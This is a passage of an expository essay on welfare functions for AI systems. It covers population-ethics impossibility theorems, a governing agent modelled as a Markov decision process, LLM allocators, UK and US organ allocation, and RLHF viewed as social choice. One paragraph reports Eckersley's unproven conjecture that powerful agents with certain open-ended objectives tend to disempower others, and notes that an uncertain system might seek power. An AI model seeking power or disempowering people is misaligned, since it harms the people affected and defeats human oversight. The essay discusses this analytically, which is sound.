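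The sum ranks 100,000 people with a well-being of 1 each above 1,000 people with 90 each, because the totals are 100,000 and 90,000. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. The average avoids it but has worse results in other cases. Suppose the 1,000 people at 90 are joined by either 1,000 people at 80, who have excellent lives, or ten people at −100, who live in torment. The average falls to 85 in the first case and only to about 88 in the second, so it ranks adding the tormented people higher. With the product, whether a new life counts as an improvement depends on the scale. The same life scores 0.5 on a scale that runs to 10 and 5 on one that runs to 100, so adding it halves the product on the first scale and multiplies it by five on the second.

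The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that such trouble isn't special to these formulas. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one of his simpler theorems, which has four conditions:

- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: for a group at a high level, there is some larger group at a low level such that it would be at least as good if everybody in both groups had a given level in between.
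- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse.

Suppose the population that satisfies the first condition is 1,000 people at welfare level 90, and that levels 1 to 3 count as very low. By dominance addition, raising the thousand to 91 and adding a large number of people at 1 makes the outcome no worse. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion implies that having everybody in this larger population at 2 is at least as good. By egalitarian dominance, having everybody at 3 is better still. But by quality, the original thousand are at least as good as any population at 3. The population at 3 is therefore both better than the original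 thousand and no better than them.

A utility function gives each population a number, so it can't rank populations in such a circle and must violate at least one of the conditions. Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single utility function. He finds problems with several ways out. One is to say that today's systems are too small to matter, but hospital software already trades length of life against its quality. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result still ranks everything, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. Mixing total and average utility at a fixed rate works only until the population grows large enough for the total to dominate.

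The obvious reply is to give up one of the conditions. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the Repugnant Conclusion and so would drop the quality condition. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build any particular answer into a powerful system while people disagree so widely about which condition is false. This argument concerns what we may impose on others under disagreement, so someone who is sure that the quality condition is false can accept all of the mathematics and still want a utility function.

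Eckersley's solution is to make the objective uncertain. In one version, the system may find two populations incomparable. He proves that a circle then needs at least two uncertain comparisons, because if only one were missing, the others would determine it. In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the n comparisons in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/n or more. For the four comparisons above, the system must give at least one condition at least a 25 per cent chance of failing.

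Theorems about aggregation are still possible without completeness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work that extends Harsanyi's approach to people who can't rank every pair of lotteries. Deciding what the system should do when it can't rank its options is harder. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. When a health service does nothing, that also changes who will be born.

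Probabilities can also bring back the problem they were meant to avoid. Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that someone who is unsure about population ethics and maximises expected moral value will, when populations are large enough, act much as if the total view were true, because the stakes are highest under that view. Eckersley's version avoids this only because his probabilities are about which outcome is better, not by how much. But a system that ignores how much is at stake will sometimes risk a disaster for a small improvement that is slightly more likely.

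He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof of either. An uncertain system might still seek more power to find out what it ought to do.

Incomparability causes a further problem when decisions come in sequence. Suppose a system can't rank 1,000 people at utility 90 against a vast population at 3, and treats either as acceptable. It might plan for the first and then switch to the second. If it also can't rank the second against 1,000 people at 89, it might later switch to those. Each switch looks permissible, but the system ends up with a population that is worse by everyone's standards than the one it first planned for. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of the options it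 has passed up and reject anything clearly worse than one of them.

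## Systems that plan or allocate with an explicit welfare function

The rules in the last section rank outcomes that somebody has already described. A system that governs also has to predict the results of its actions, and because it acts repeatedly, each choice affects what is possible later. Berdoz and Wattenhofer model this mathematically for a governing agent. Other researchers have put welfare formulas into simulated societies, and since 2018 the UK has used a formula to decide which patient is offered a donated liver.

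### A government as a decision process

The model is a version of the Markov decision process, the standard description in machine learning of an agent that acts step by step. It has five parts:

- A state describes the whole society at one moment, including everybody's situation and their surroundings. There can be infinitely many states.
- An action is one of a finite list of decisions that people have delegated to the agent.
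- The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- The reward for an action is the expected social welfare in the next state, where social welfare is a power mean of everyone's utilities.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later welfare. Each further step into the future multiplies the weight by γ.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call this a social Markov decision process. Expected discounted welfare, which an aligned agent always maximises, is the expected value of

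W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …

where W(s₁) is social welfare in the next state, W(s₂) in the one after that, and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so a past event, such as the promise to Cara's village, can matter only through the description of the present state.

Suppose W is the average rating and each step is a year. Timetable B gives an average of 6 every year. Timetable A gives 6.67 in its first year, but people in Cara's village then buy cars, the route loses money, and the company can never again offer a timetable that averages above 4. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, while A is worth 6.67 + 0.9 × 40 = 42.67. An aligned agent runs B, and would run A only if γ were below 0.25.

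Berdoz and Wattenhofer discount the future because people prefer immediate rewards. That is a fair description of how people see their own future, but the formula also discounts harm to people who had no say in the decision. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a harm thirty years away counts for about 4 per cent of the same harm today.

The model combines people's utilities within each period and then adds up the periods, and this order matters for every rule except the sum. If Ann has a utility of 10 and Ben 0 this year, and the reverse next year, the lowest utility is 0 in both years. A maximin agent would therefore choose to give them 4 each in both years, even though each would get a total of 10 from taking turns and only 8 from the equal split.

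### How the agent plans

Many learning systems learn by trial and error, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule this out for a government because a bad experiment could ruin people's lives. Their agent relies instead on a world model, which estimates the probabilities of the next states, and on a random sample of citizens, the assessors, who report how much utility they would have in the states the model predicts.

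To evaluate an action, the agent draws several possible next states from the world model and averages the welfare that the assessors' reports imply. It then draws more next states, considers every action available in each, and repeats this down to a fixed depth. Finally, it picks the action with the highest estimated total.

Such an agent can't be perfectly aligned, because both the model and the sample contain errors. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore define a probably approximately aligned policy. From any state, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve. Their theorem says that a computable policy of this kind exists for any ε above 0 and any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, provided that for every state and action

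D(p‖p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8R²).

p stands for the true probabilities and p̂ for the model's. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, measured in nats. It is zero when the model is right and infinite when the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen. The theorem covers every power mean except the two extremes, which equal the lowest and the highest utility.

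### What the accuracy condition demands

With ratings from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.9, discounted welfare runs from 0 to 100, so R is 100. A tolerance of 5 per cent is 5 points, the same as losing half a point every year for ever. The condition becomes

D < 0.05² × 0.1⁴ / 8 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

If an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the model's estimate has to be between 49.9875 and 50.0125 per cent. Estimating the bias of a coin with a standard error of 0.0125 percentage points takes 16 million tosses. No government can try a tax reform that many times, and the model has to be this accurate for every action in every state, including states no society has ever been in.

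The condition gets stricter the further ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls to 3.1 × 10⁻¹² nats. The limit also depends on which range of utility the 5 per cent refers to. In their conference slides, Berdoz and Wattenhofer state the same theorem using the range of utility in a single step, which replaces the fourth power of 1 − γ with the sixth. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 5 per cent of one year's range would therefore require a model within 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

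The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with a worse model may still choose well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. "Computable" here means only that the number of simulations and ballots doesn't grow with the number of possible states. The number can still be enormous. In the example above, with three available actions and even with a perfect world model, the paper's settings require the agent to look more than 70 years ahead and to simulate billions of futures for every action at every step. The full tree contains more than 10⁸⁰⁰ simulated states.

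Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a more efficient algorithm might reduce the number of simulations but would not solve the problem of the model. They also say that such a policy is unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions, because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

### Polling a sample of the public

For a single predicted state, sampling works well with the sum or the average. If the agent polls 1,000 people out of a million on a scale from 0 to 10, there is at least a 98.6 per cent chance that the average of their ratings is within half a point of the true average.

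The theorem excludes maximin because sampling can fail almost completely under it. Suppose one person in a population of a million has a utility of 1 and everybody else has at least 5. A random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of including that person; otherwise, the agent reports a lowest utility of 5 or more. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the worst-off person, the agent would have to poll 950,000 people.

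The 99.9 per cent figure is a worst case. If a thousand people shared the lowest utility, the sample would miss all of them only about 37 per cent of the time, and if the next-worst person had a utility of 1.1, missing the worst-off person would hardly matter. A real administration could also use complaints or home visits to find people who are doing badly, instead of relying on a random draw. But random polling fails when hardship is rare and extreme, and someone may want maximin because they worry about exactly that case.

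The product lies in between, and the number of assessors needed to estimate it depends on how low utilities can go. On a scale from 1 to 10, the paper's guarantee needs about seven times as many assessors for the product as for the average. If utilities can go down to 0.1, it needs about 24 times as many.

These figures are for one state, but the planning theorem requires the estimates to hold across the whole tree of simulated futures. In the example above, the agent would have to poll all but about 140 of the million people, even for the average, and ask each of them to rate billions of hypothetical societies. A practical system would have to predict people's ratings with another model, which would add errors of its own.

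### Blocking the worst actions

Because the full guarantee is out of reach, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a weaker one. They take any existing policy, such as one built on a language model, and block the actions that might lead to a destructive state. A state is destructive if even the best possible policy starting from it couldn't reach a chosen minimum level of expected discounted welfare.

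In the bus example, let the floor be 50. Timetable A is destructive, since the best the company can do afterwards is worth 40. Timetable B isn't, since it leaves 60 within reach. The agent estimates the total value of each action and lets it through only if the estimate is at least

0.9 × 50 + 10 + α = 55 + α.

The 10 is the highest rating anyone can have in the first year. Including it prevents one wonderful year from hiding a ruined future. The margin α covers the errors in the model, the poll and the simulations. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions in the original policy's proportions. (The published formula for this step divides by the probability of the blocked actions, where it should divide by the probability of the allowed ones.)

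Timetable B has an estimated value of 60, so it passes only if α is at most 5. Even with unlimited polling and simulation, this requires a model that predicts a 50% chance to within a quarter of a percentage point. If the model can be off by more than about 2.25 points, α exceeds 45. Nothing can then pass, because the highest possible value is 100, and the agent stops acting. The accuracy requirement is much easier to meet than the first theorem's, but a forecast of how a tax change will affect employment can easily miss by more than two points.

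The guarantee covers only what remains possible, so a policy could pass the test every year and keep a good future within reach without ever bringing it about. The guarantee also applies to one state at a time. With δ at 1 per cent and independent errors, the probability of at least one destructive action in a hundred decisions could be about 63 per cent. When the agent stops, the old tax rates stay in force, which may also be harmful.

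The idea seems more useful, though, as a veto on someone else's proposals than as a full planner. A ministry could ask for a rough forecast of a proposal's worst results without claiming to know which proposal is best.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge several other assumptions. They assume that people's preferences and the membership of society stay fixed, though a government's decisions may change both. They also assume that assessors can observe and evaluate the whole state of society, though a real assessor may know very little about life in the next town. The utilities have to be comparable in whatever way the chosen formula requires, which they treat as a philosophical question outside the paper's scope. Nobody can measure the model's error exactly without knowing the true dynamics, so in practice the agent would have to use a cautious estimate.

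### Planners in simulated societies

Researchers can avoid most of these problems in a simulation because they write the dynamics and the utility functions themselves. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in its final form in 2022. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses while a planner set their tax rates, and both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The learned taxes achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity than Emmanuel Saez's formula from tax theory.

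In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, groups of four people with unequal starting funds played an investment game, and an AI learned to divide the proceeds to win their votes. Its scheme was more popular than the standard alternatives. The AI maximised votes rather than a sum of utilities, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

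In the LLM Economist (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues used a language model as the planner. It proposed tax brackets for up to a hundred simulated workers with profiles based on US census data, and they reported higher total welfare than under Saez's formula. Because the workers' utilities were part of the program, the result is evidence about search and planning, but little evidence of whether a planner could find out what real taxpayers value.

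*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, from 2026, isn't about taxes, but it shows how much depends on what goes into the score. Six language-model agents live on a small grid for 40 turns and collect materials for two building projects. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the one that has contributed least. An automated search looks for the set of rules that gives the highest value of

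0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict.

The rules it found scored 0.556, against 0.249 for a simple instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules that a language model wrote in one go. The survival term, which the paper presents as a concern for the worst-off in the spirit of Rawls, doesn't separate the three sets of rules. The Overseer eliminates four of the six agents under any rules, so survival can't rise above a third, and all three sets reached that maximum. Most of the improvement came from productivity, which rose from 30 per cent under the simple instruction to 91 per cent. The agents' share of social actions fell from 62.2 to 0.9 per cent, which helps the score because talking takes up turns. None of the three terms measures the agents' perceived utility, and a high score mainly reflects finished buildings.

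### Language models as allocators

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 language models distribute opportunities without being told which welfare function to use. Each model allocated tasks to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. It received general-knowledge questions or mathematics problems one at a time and chose which recipient should attempt each. There were 63 series of 50 tasks, and a failed task could go to another recipient. The researchers sorted the tasks so that the same recipients did best throughout a series, which meant that giving every recipient a turn lowered the returns.

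They treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount. Efficiency was the number of successes divided by the cost of the answers. The overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
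|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best language model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest language model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two one-line rules beat all 20 models, and picking recipients at random beat 15 of them. The models' ranking had little to do with their popularity as chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared first place in a public ranking of chatbots, came 13th and 19th here.

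Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, because they accepted severe inequality for the sake of productivity. But the figures look more like the result of poor allocation than of a moral view. A utilitarian could have reached an efficiency of about 122 by following the second rule, while the most efficient model reached 69. GPT-5-High distributed tasks much more unequally than a random draw but was only about a third more efficient. The set-up may have contributed, since the models saw only the three latest turns, while the simple rules used running totals.

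The models were also easy to influence. Limits on the length of their answers made the distribution more unequal, and threats or temptations in the prompt made it fairer but less efficient. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may allocate better. But a developer who wants a particular welfare function can avoid the uncertainty by implementing it in ordinary code, as with the one-line rules.

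### The UK's liver formula

Organ allocation is a real example of that approach. Until 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to estimated need. Since then, livers have been matched to patients nationally. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim is to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit, which should increase the years of life gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

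The National Liver Offering Scheme uses the Transplant Benefit Score for most patients. *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a guide from the liver disease charity PSC Support, lists the patient's age, time on the waiting list and blood test results among the inputs. The score also depends on features of the donor. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would survive after the transplant. The expected benefit is the difference between the two predictions.

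The score only looks five years ahead. Suppose a liver could go to Dan, who is 30, or to Eve, who is 62.

| Expected years of life | With transplant | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, next five years | 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Eve, next five years | 4.4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Dan, whole life | 35 | 4 | 31 |
| Eve, whole life | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The score gives the liver to Eve, although Dan would gain more than twice as many years, because it counts at most five years of gain for any patient. A young patient therefore gets no credit for the decades after that. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) makes this complaint. The five-year limit dates from the start of the scheme, when longer-term data were lacking. The response calls for more weight on later years now that more data exist.

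A second complaint concerns the role of age within the five years. The same response quotes research which found that the algorithm favours older patients because it predicts that the benefit of a transplant rises with age. A longer follow-up period wouldn't necessarily correct this if the prediction comes from how the waiting-list model treats age.

After the scheme began, livers did move from younger to older patients, but death rates also became more equal across ages and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Someone who cares most about preventing imminent deaths could see the shift as a success. If Dan can safely wait for the next liver, giving this one to Eve may save them both. This defence fails if someone like Eve outranks him every time, and a score that ranks patients for one liver at a time can't show whether that happens.

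The predictions are also sensitive to technical choices. In 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant reported that an attempt to update the score's estimates had produced some unexpected results. The investigation raised the question of which year's registrations the model should use as its baseline, and the advisory group agreed to use the latest group, from 2013 to 2016, instead of the earliest year. This choice can affect who gets a liver, although patients are unlikely to have views on it.

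*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), written with members of NHS Blood and Transplant's advisory group, is the closest to an official reply. It reports that the scheme met its objectives in its first two years, because deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after transplants didn't get worse. Monitoring continues, and signs that some patients may be disadvantaged are under investigation. This is good evidence that the system as a whole improved, but it can't isolate the effect of the score, because the switch to national matching happened at the same time. A lower overall death rate also doesn't answer a complaint about who gets the livers.

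NHS Blood and Transplant has since opened a review of whether to keep the scheme in its current form or change it, according to the British Liver Trust, which is helping to collect patients' views. The patient groups sent their response in September 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report covering the period up to about then, still describes the 2018 arrangement. That arrangement applies to livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to centres rather than to named patients.

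The Transplant Benefit Score adds up predicted survival and treats a month of severe illness as equal to a month of good health, so it doesn't measure perceived utility. The patient groups acknowledge that comparing quality of life across liver diseases is hard, but they say it is essential to try.

### Asking people what a transplant system should achieve

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) began by showing participants two sets of results for a whole transplant system and asking which they preferred. Earlier surveys had asked which of two patients should come first, or whether blood type matters more than distance. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions mix up means and ends.

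Each set contained six figures, such as the average years of life gained per heart and the share of patients surviving a year on the waiting list. An algorithm chose each new pair based on the earlier answers and needed about 40 comparisons per person. It used the answers to calculate how much weight each participant gave to each goal.

| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
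| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter transport distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those with blood type O or with antibodies that make a match difficult. The 26 participants were recruited through academic communities, so the averages don't represent patients or the public. Participants also disagreed a lot, and for biologically disadvantaged patients the standard deviation is larger than the average weight.

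The weights described individual participants fairly well. They predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers in ten further comparisons per person, or 80 per cent excluding the pairs that participants found too close to call. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average participant's utility and tested it on historical US data from April to December 2019. Their policy scored 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current US policy and 0.466 for the best allocation in hindsight, made by a planner who knew which hearts and patients were coming. Zilberstein and colleagues report that their policy achieved 95 per cent of the optimum and the current one 66 per cent.

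Such ratios need a meaningful zero, and the zero here depends on how the researchers scaled the six goals. Adding 1 to every score would preserve all the preferences but change 66 per cent to 89. It is fairer to say that the new policy closes 84 per cent of the gap between the current policy and the optimum, because that figure doesn't depend on the zero. A much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain, closes 77 per cent of the gap.

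Most of the improvement comes from targeting years of life, and the survey adds a smaller correction. The trained policy yields 10.10 years of life per donor, compared with 10.21 under the simple policy, but it raises the transplant rate from 60.8 to 66.2 per cent for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and from 56.2 to 59.5 per cent for biologically disadvantaged ones. Many people would accept that trade-off, but without a survey the designers would have had to guess whether they would.

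The British score predicts a benefit to the patient, regardless of anyone's opinion of that benefit. The American utility function records how 26 observers judge outcomes for other people, so it is closer to Bergson's idea of making ethical judgements explicit than to a sum of perceived utilities. Neither uses patients' own ratings of how good an outcome would be for them. Predicted survival may well be better evidence than such a rating for a patient who might die before giving a second one. The observers' judgements are more useful for questions that survival data can't settle, such as how much efficiency to give up for disadvantaged patients.

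### Claimants and everyone else

The heart study also leaves open whose judgements to collect. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) examines this question for AI systems that decide on welfare benefits, which can be faster than public servants but may wrongly reject more people. Across three studies, 3,249 participants in the US and the UK considered different combinations of speed and error.

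In the first study, 987 Americans rated each combination of speed and false rejections from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was one to six weeks faster and made 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. In the second study, with 1,462 people in the UK, the figure was 5 points.

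Claimants were less willing to use the AI than non-claimants, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants. In a group with that composition, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A planner that polls random citizens, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's does, would therefore mostly measure non-claimants' views of a system that makes decisions about other people.

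In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, and the results suggest that errors aren't claimants' main objection. Claimants gave accuracy 9 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about half as much weight. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants care about other things the survey didn't include. In the UK study, telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no significant effect on their preferences, so the missing consideration probably isn't just the right to appeal.

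The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points in the US study and 4.2 in the UK one, even though the UK participants earned a small payment for each accurate guess. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US, but in the UK they were off by only 0.9, an error that could be due to chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, guessed no better than the rest.

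These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and Dong and colleagues collected the data in 2022 and 2024, so attitudes may have changed since. But non-claimants erred in the same direction in both studies, and polling more of them wouldn't remove the errors.

The problem may lie in the survey scale rather than in the sum. Like range normalisation, the scale gives everyone the same 100 points, even though a claimant who might miss the rent after a wrongful rejection has much more at stake than a taxpayer who saves a few pounds. A benefits office could ask claimants separately and give their answers more weight, but it would have to decide how much more, and it couldn't work that out from the averages in a survey like this one.

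## Learning one objective from many people's feedback

The heart study estimated a utility function for each participant and then explicitly averaged them. Developers of language models usually skip the individual estimates. They pool comparisons from many people, fit one scoring function to them, and train the model to produce answers with high scores. The fitting procedure determines how much each person's preferences count relative to others', even though nobody writes those weights down.

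### From comparisons to one reward

The standard method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it in three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number, so that the numbers predict the raters' choices.
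3. The language model learns to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that answer y beats answer z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 means that the better answer wins 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This treats all the choices as coming from one person who sometimes slips, so a disagreement between Ann and Cara has the same effect as Ann changing her mind.

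Suppose the bus company used this method on its timetables. Ann and Ben prefer A to B and B to C, and Cara has the opposite order, so two-thirds of comparisons favour A over B, B over C and A over C. The best-fitting rewards are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. A perfect fit would need the same gap between every pair, but the gap between A and C has to be the sum of the other two. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 72 per cent of the time, and that A beats B and B beats C 61 per cent of the time each.

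In the third step, the penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the system starts by choosing each timetable a third of the time, λ = 1 gives A 50 per cent, B 31 per cent and C 19 per cent. With λ = 0.1, A gets 99 per cent, so Cara's opposition has almost no effect even though the passengers are split two to one.

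### The learned reward ranks answers by Borda score

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by Borda score if the developers know the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair and the reward model can give each answer any number.

At the best fit, no small change to a single answer's reward can improve the fit. Setting the derivative for y to zero gives

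average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda score of y.

The reward model therefore predicts every answer's overall win rate correctly, even where it gets particular pairs wrong. For timetable A, it predicts win rates of 61 and 72 per cent, which average to the true 67. Against a fixed set of alternatives, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

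The result is older than RLHF. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits it to a 2009 article, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

Under Borda scoring, a compromise that few people mind can beat an answer that many love and many hate. Some people see this as a merit, while others complain that it favours bland answers. Developers often change the rule without meaning to. If they replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, they get the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win.

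For the timetables, the Borda scores are 67 per cent for A, 50 for B and 33 for C. As before, doubling Cara's ratings to correct for her caution moves the utilitarian choice to B. But she still prefers C to B and B to A, so her comparisons and the rewards stay the same, and the system still chooses A. If people always pick the option they prefer, collecting more comparisons will never distinguish the original ratings from the doubled ones.

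### What noisy choices reveal

Raters' inconsistency helps show how strong their preferences are, because someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A rarely will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how consistently people choose.

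If we divide the passengers' ratings by ten, with Cara's doubled, and set β to 1, B has a Borda score of 51.2 per cent and A has 50.2, so RLHF chooses B, the timetable with the highest total. With β = 5, A scores 57.0 and B only 51.9, so RLHF again chooses A. The switch happens at about β = 2.7.

The curve σ is nearly straight around zero and flattens out further away. Where it is straight, the share of people choosing x over y rises in proportion to the average difference in utility, which is what a utilitarian wants to know. Doubling a strong preference hardly changes how often a person chooses each option, because the curve is flat there, so consistent raters' choices reveal less about intensity than hesitant raters' choices do.

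All of this assumes that β is the same for everyone. If Cara answers carefully and Ann clicks through the questions while watching television, Cara's choices will be more consistent, and the model will infer that she has stronger preferences even if she only paid more attention. We can use noise to put different people's utilities on one scale only if we assume that equal differences in utility make everyone equally hesitant. Comparisons alone can't test that assumption, and neither could Robbins's observations.

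Asking each person more than once reveals more about their preferences. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two answers, or half the people strongly prefer each one. A single comparison per person gives a 50–50 split in both cases. If people answer the same question twice and their errors are independent, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time and people with strong preferences almost never will. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, under certain conditions on the structure of those preferences. Developers could then optimise any welfare function, including egalitarian ones. Other possible sources of information are best-of-three questions and the time people take to answer.

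### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves in the worst case. They assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons, and choices that follow the noisy model above.

Some loss is provably unavoidable. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8 per cent of passengers value a night bus at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value the night bus at 0 and each of the other options at 0.01. Every pair of options then splits the passengers almost exactly 50–50. In pairs that include the night bus, the few people who always choose it balance the many who lean slightly the other way. The night bus has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other option, but a system with one comparison per passenger can't identify it and, when there are many options, is very unlikely to pick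 it.

| β | Chance of preferring an option worth 1 to one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column is (β/2)(1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ), and the last column is its square. The third column applies to every method if each person makes one comparison and there are many options. If people make more comparisons, it still applies to methods that give very little probability to an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. RLHF's worst case lies between the two columns, and for large β it is at least about β, twice the minimum.

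With a drift penalty, RLHF can do much worse. Suppose β = 10 and a prompt has three possible answers. Out of every thousand people, 999 value the first answer at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1. The remaining person values only the second, at 1. Suppose also that the third answer appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as either of the others. The rewards for the first two answers then depend almost entirely on how often each beats the third. Both nearly always lose, but the second loses slightly less often because one person strongly prefers it, so it gets a higher reward than the first. This does no harm if the system can choose the third answer. But if the starting model almost never writes the third answer and the penalty keeps it that way, RLHF moves to the second, which has an average utility of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the first.

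Gölz and colleagues show that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the loss has no bound that depends only on β. These are worst cases, and the exponential example needs comparisons of answers that the starting model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss from RLHF can be when the raters' comparisons come from the starting model itself. Their results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

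Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not using a reward. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any rival policy that stays equally close to the starting model. In practice, developers approximate such a policy by training a model against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the value in the third column of the table, regardless of how the pairs are drawn or how tightly drift is limited. In the example above, 73 per cent of people's choices favour the first answer over the second, so Nash learning chooses the first.

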